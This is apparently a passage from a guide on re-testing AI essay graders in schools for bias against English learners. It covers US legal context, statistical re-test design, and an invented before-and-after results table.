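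In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. A school that knowingly puts students' race in a grading prompt therefore takes a clearer legal risk than one whose grader penalizes a dialect without anyone intending it. American law also requires schools to help English learners overcome language barriers, so a school using a tool that ignores language background may still have to provide that help in another way. Schools also need to check their state's rules on automated decisions.

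### Testing again after a fix

A re-test should begin with the same cases, scored in the same way. The tester runs the old and new versions of the system during the same days, because the provider may have changed the model since the first test. The re-test has to include all the original cases, not just those with the largest gaps. Suppose a school re-tests only the 20 essays out of 200 that showed the largest gap in a single run of the earlier worked example. Their average gap in that run would be about 11 points, mostly by chance. On a second run it would be about 1.2 points even if nobody had fixed anything.

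The tester then uses new cases, because developers often adjust a prompt until the known examples come out right, and the adjustment may work only for those examples. With 200 new essays and five runs per version, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 points for each system, and that of the improvement is 0.18 × √2, or 0.25. A fall from 1.2 to 0.2 points would therefore have a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.5 points. The tester should also check that the remaining gap is within the margin set before the first test, since a significant improvement can still leave too large a gap.

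Next, the tester tries a different cue for the same group. If the fix removed a label, the tester uses names, dialect or the phrasing of language learners.

The last check is whether the model still adapts to users when doing so helps them. Eloundou and colleagues observe that "the chatbot which never responds has zero name bias", so the tester includes users who ask for simpler language, questions whose right answer depends on identity, and students with a stated need. Overall accuracy and the amount of useful content should not have fallen for any group, and refusals should not have risen.

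In this invented example, a school has removed all information about the student from a tool that grades and comments on essays:

| Check | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Same essays: points lost because of the English learner label | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| New essays: points lost because of the label | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| New essays: points lost because of learners' phrasing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Comments on verb tenses when the teacher asks for them | 40% | 10% |

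Deleting the label necessarily removed its effect, but it did not address the effect of phrasing, and it also removed the teacher's request. The school should restore the teacher's note, score language separately from content, and run all four checks again. It should repeat the checks whenever the model, the prompt or the information in the student records changes.
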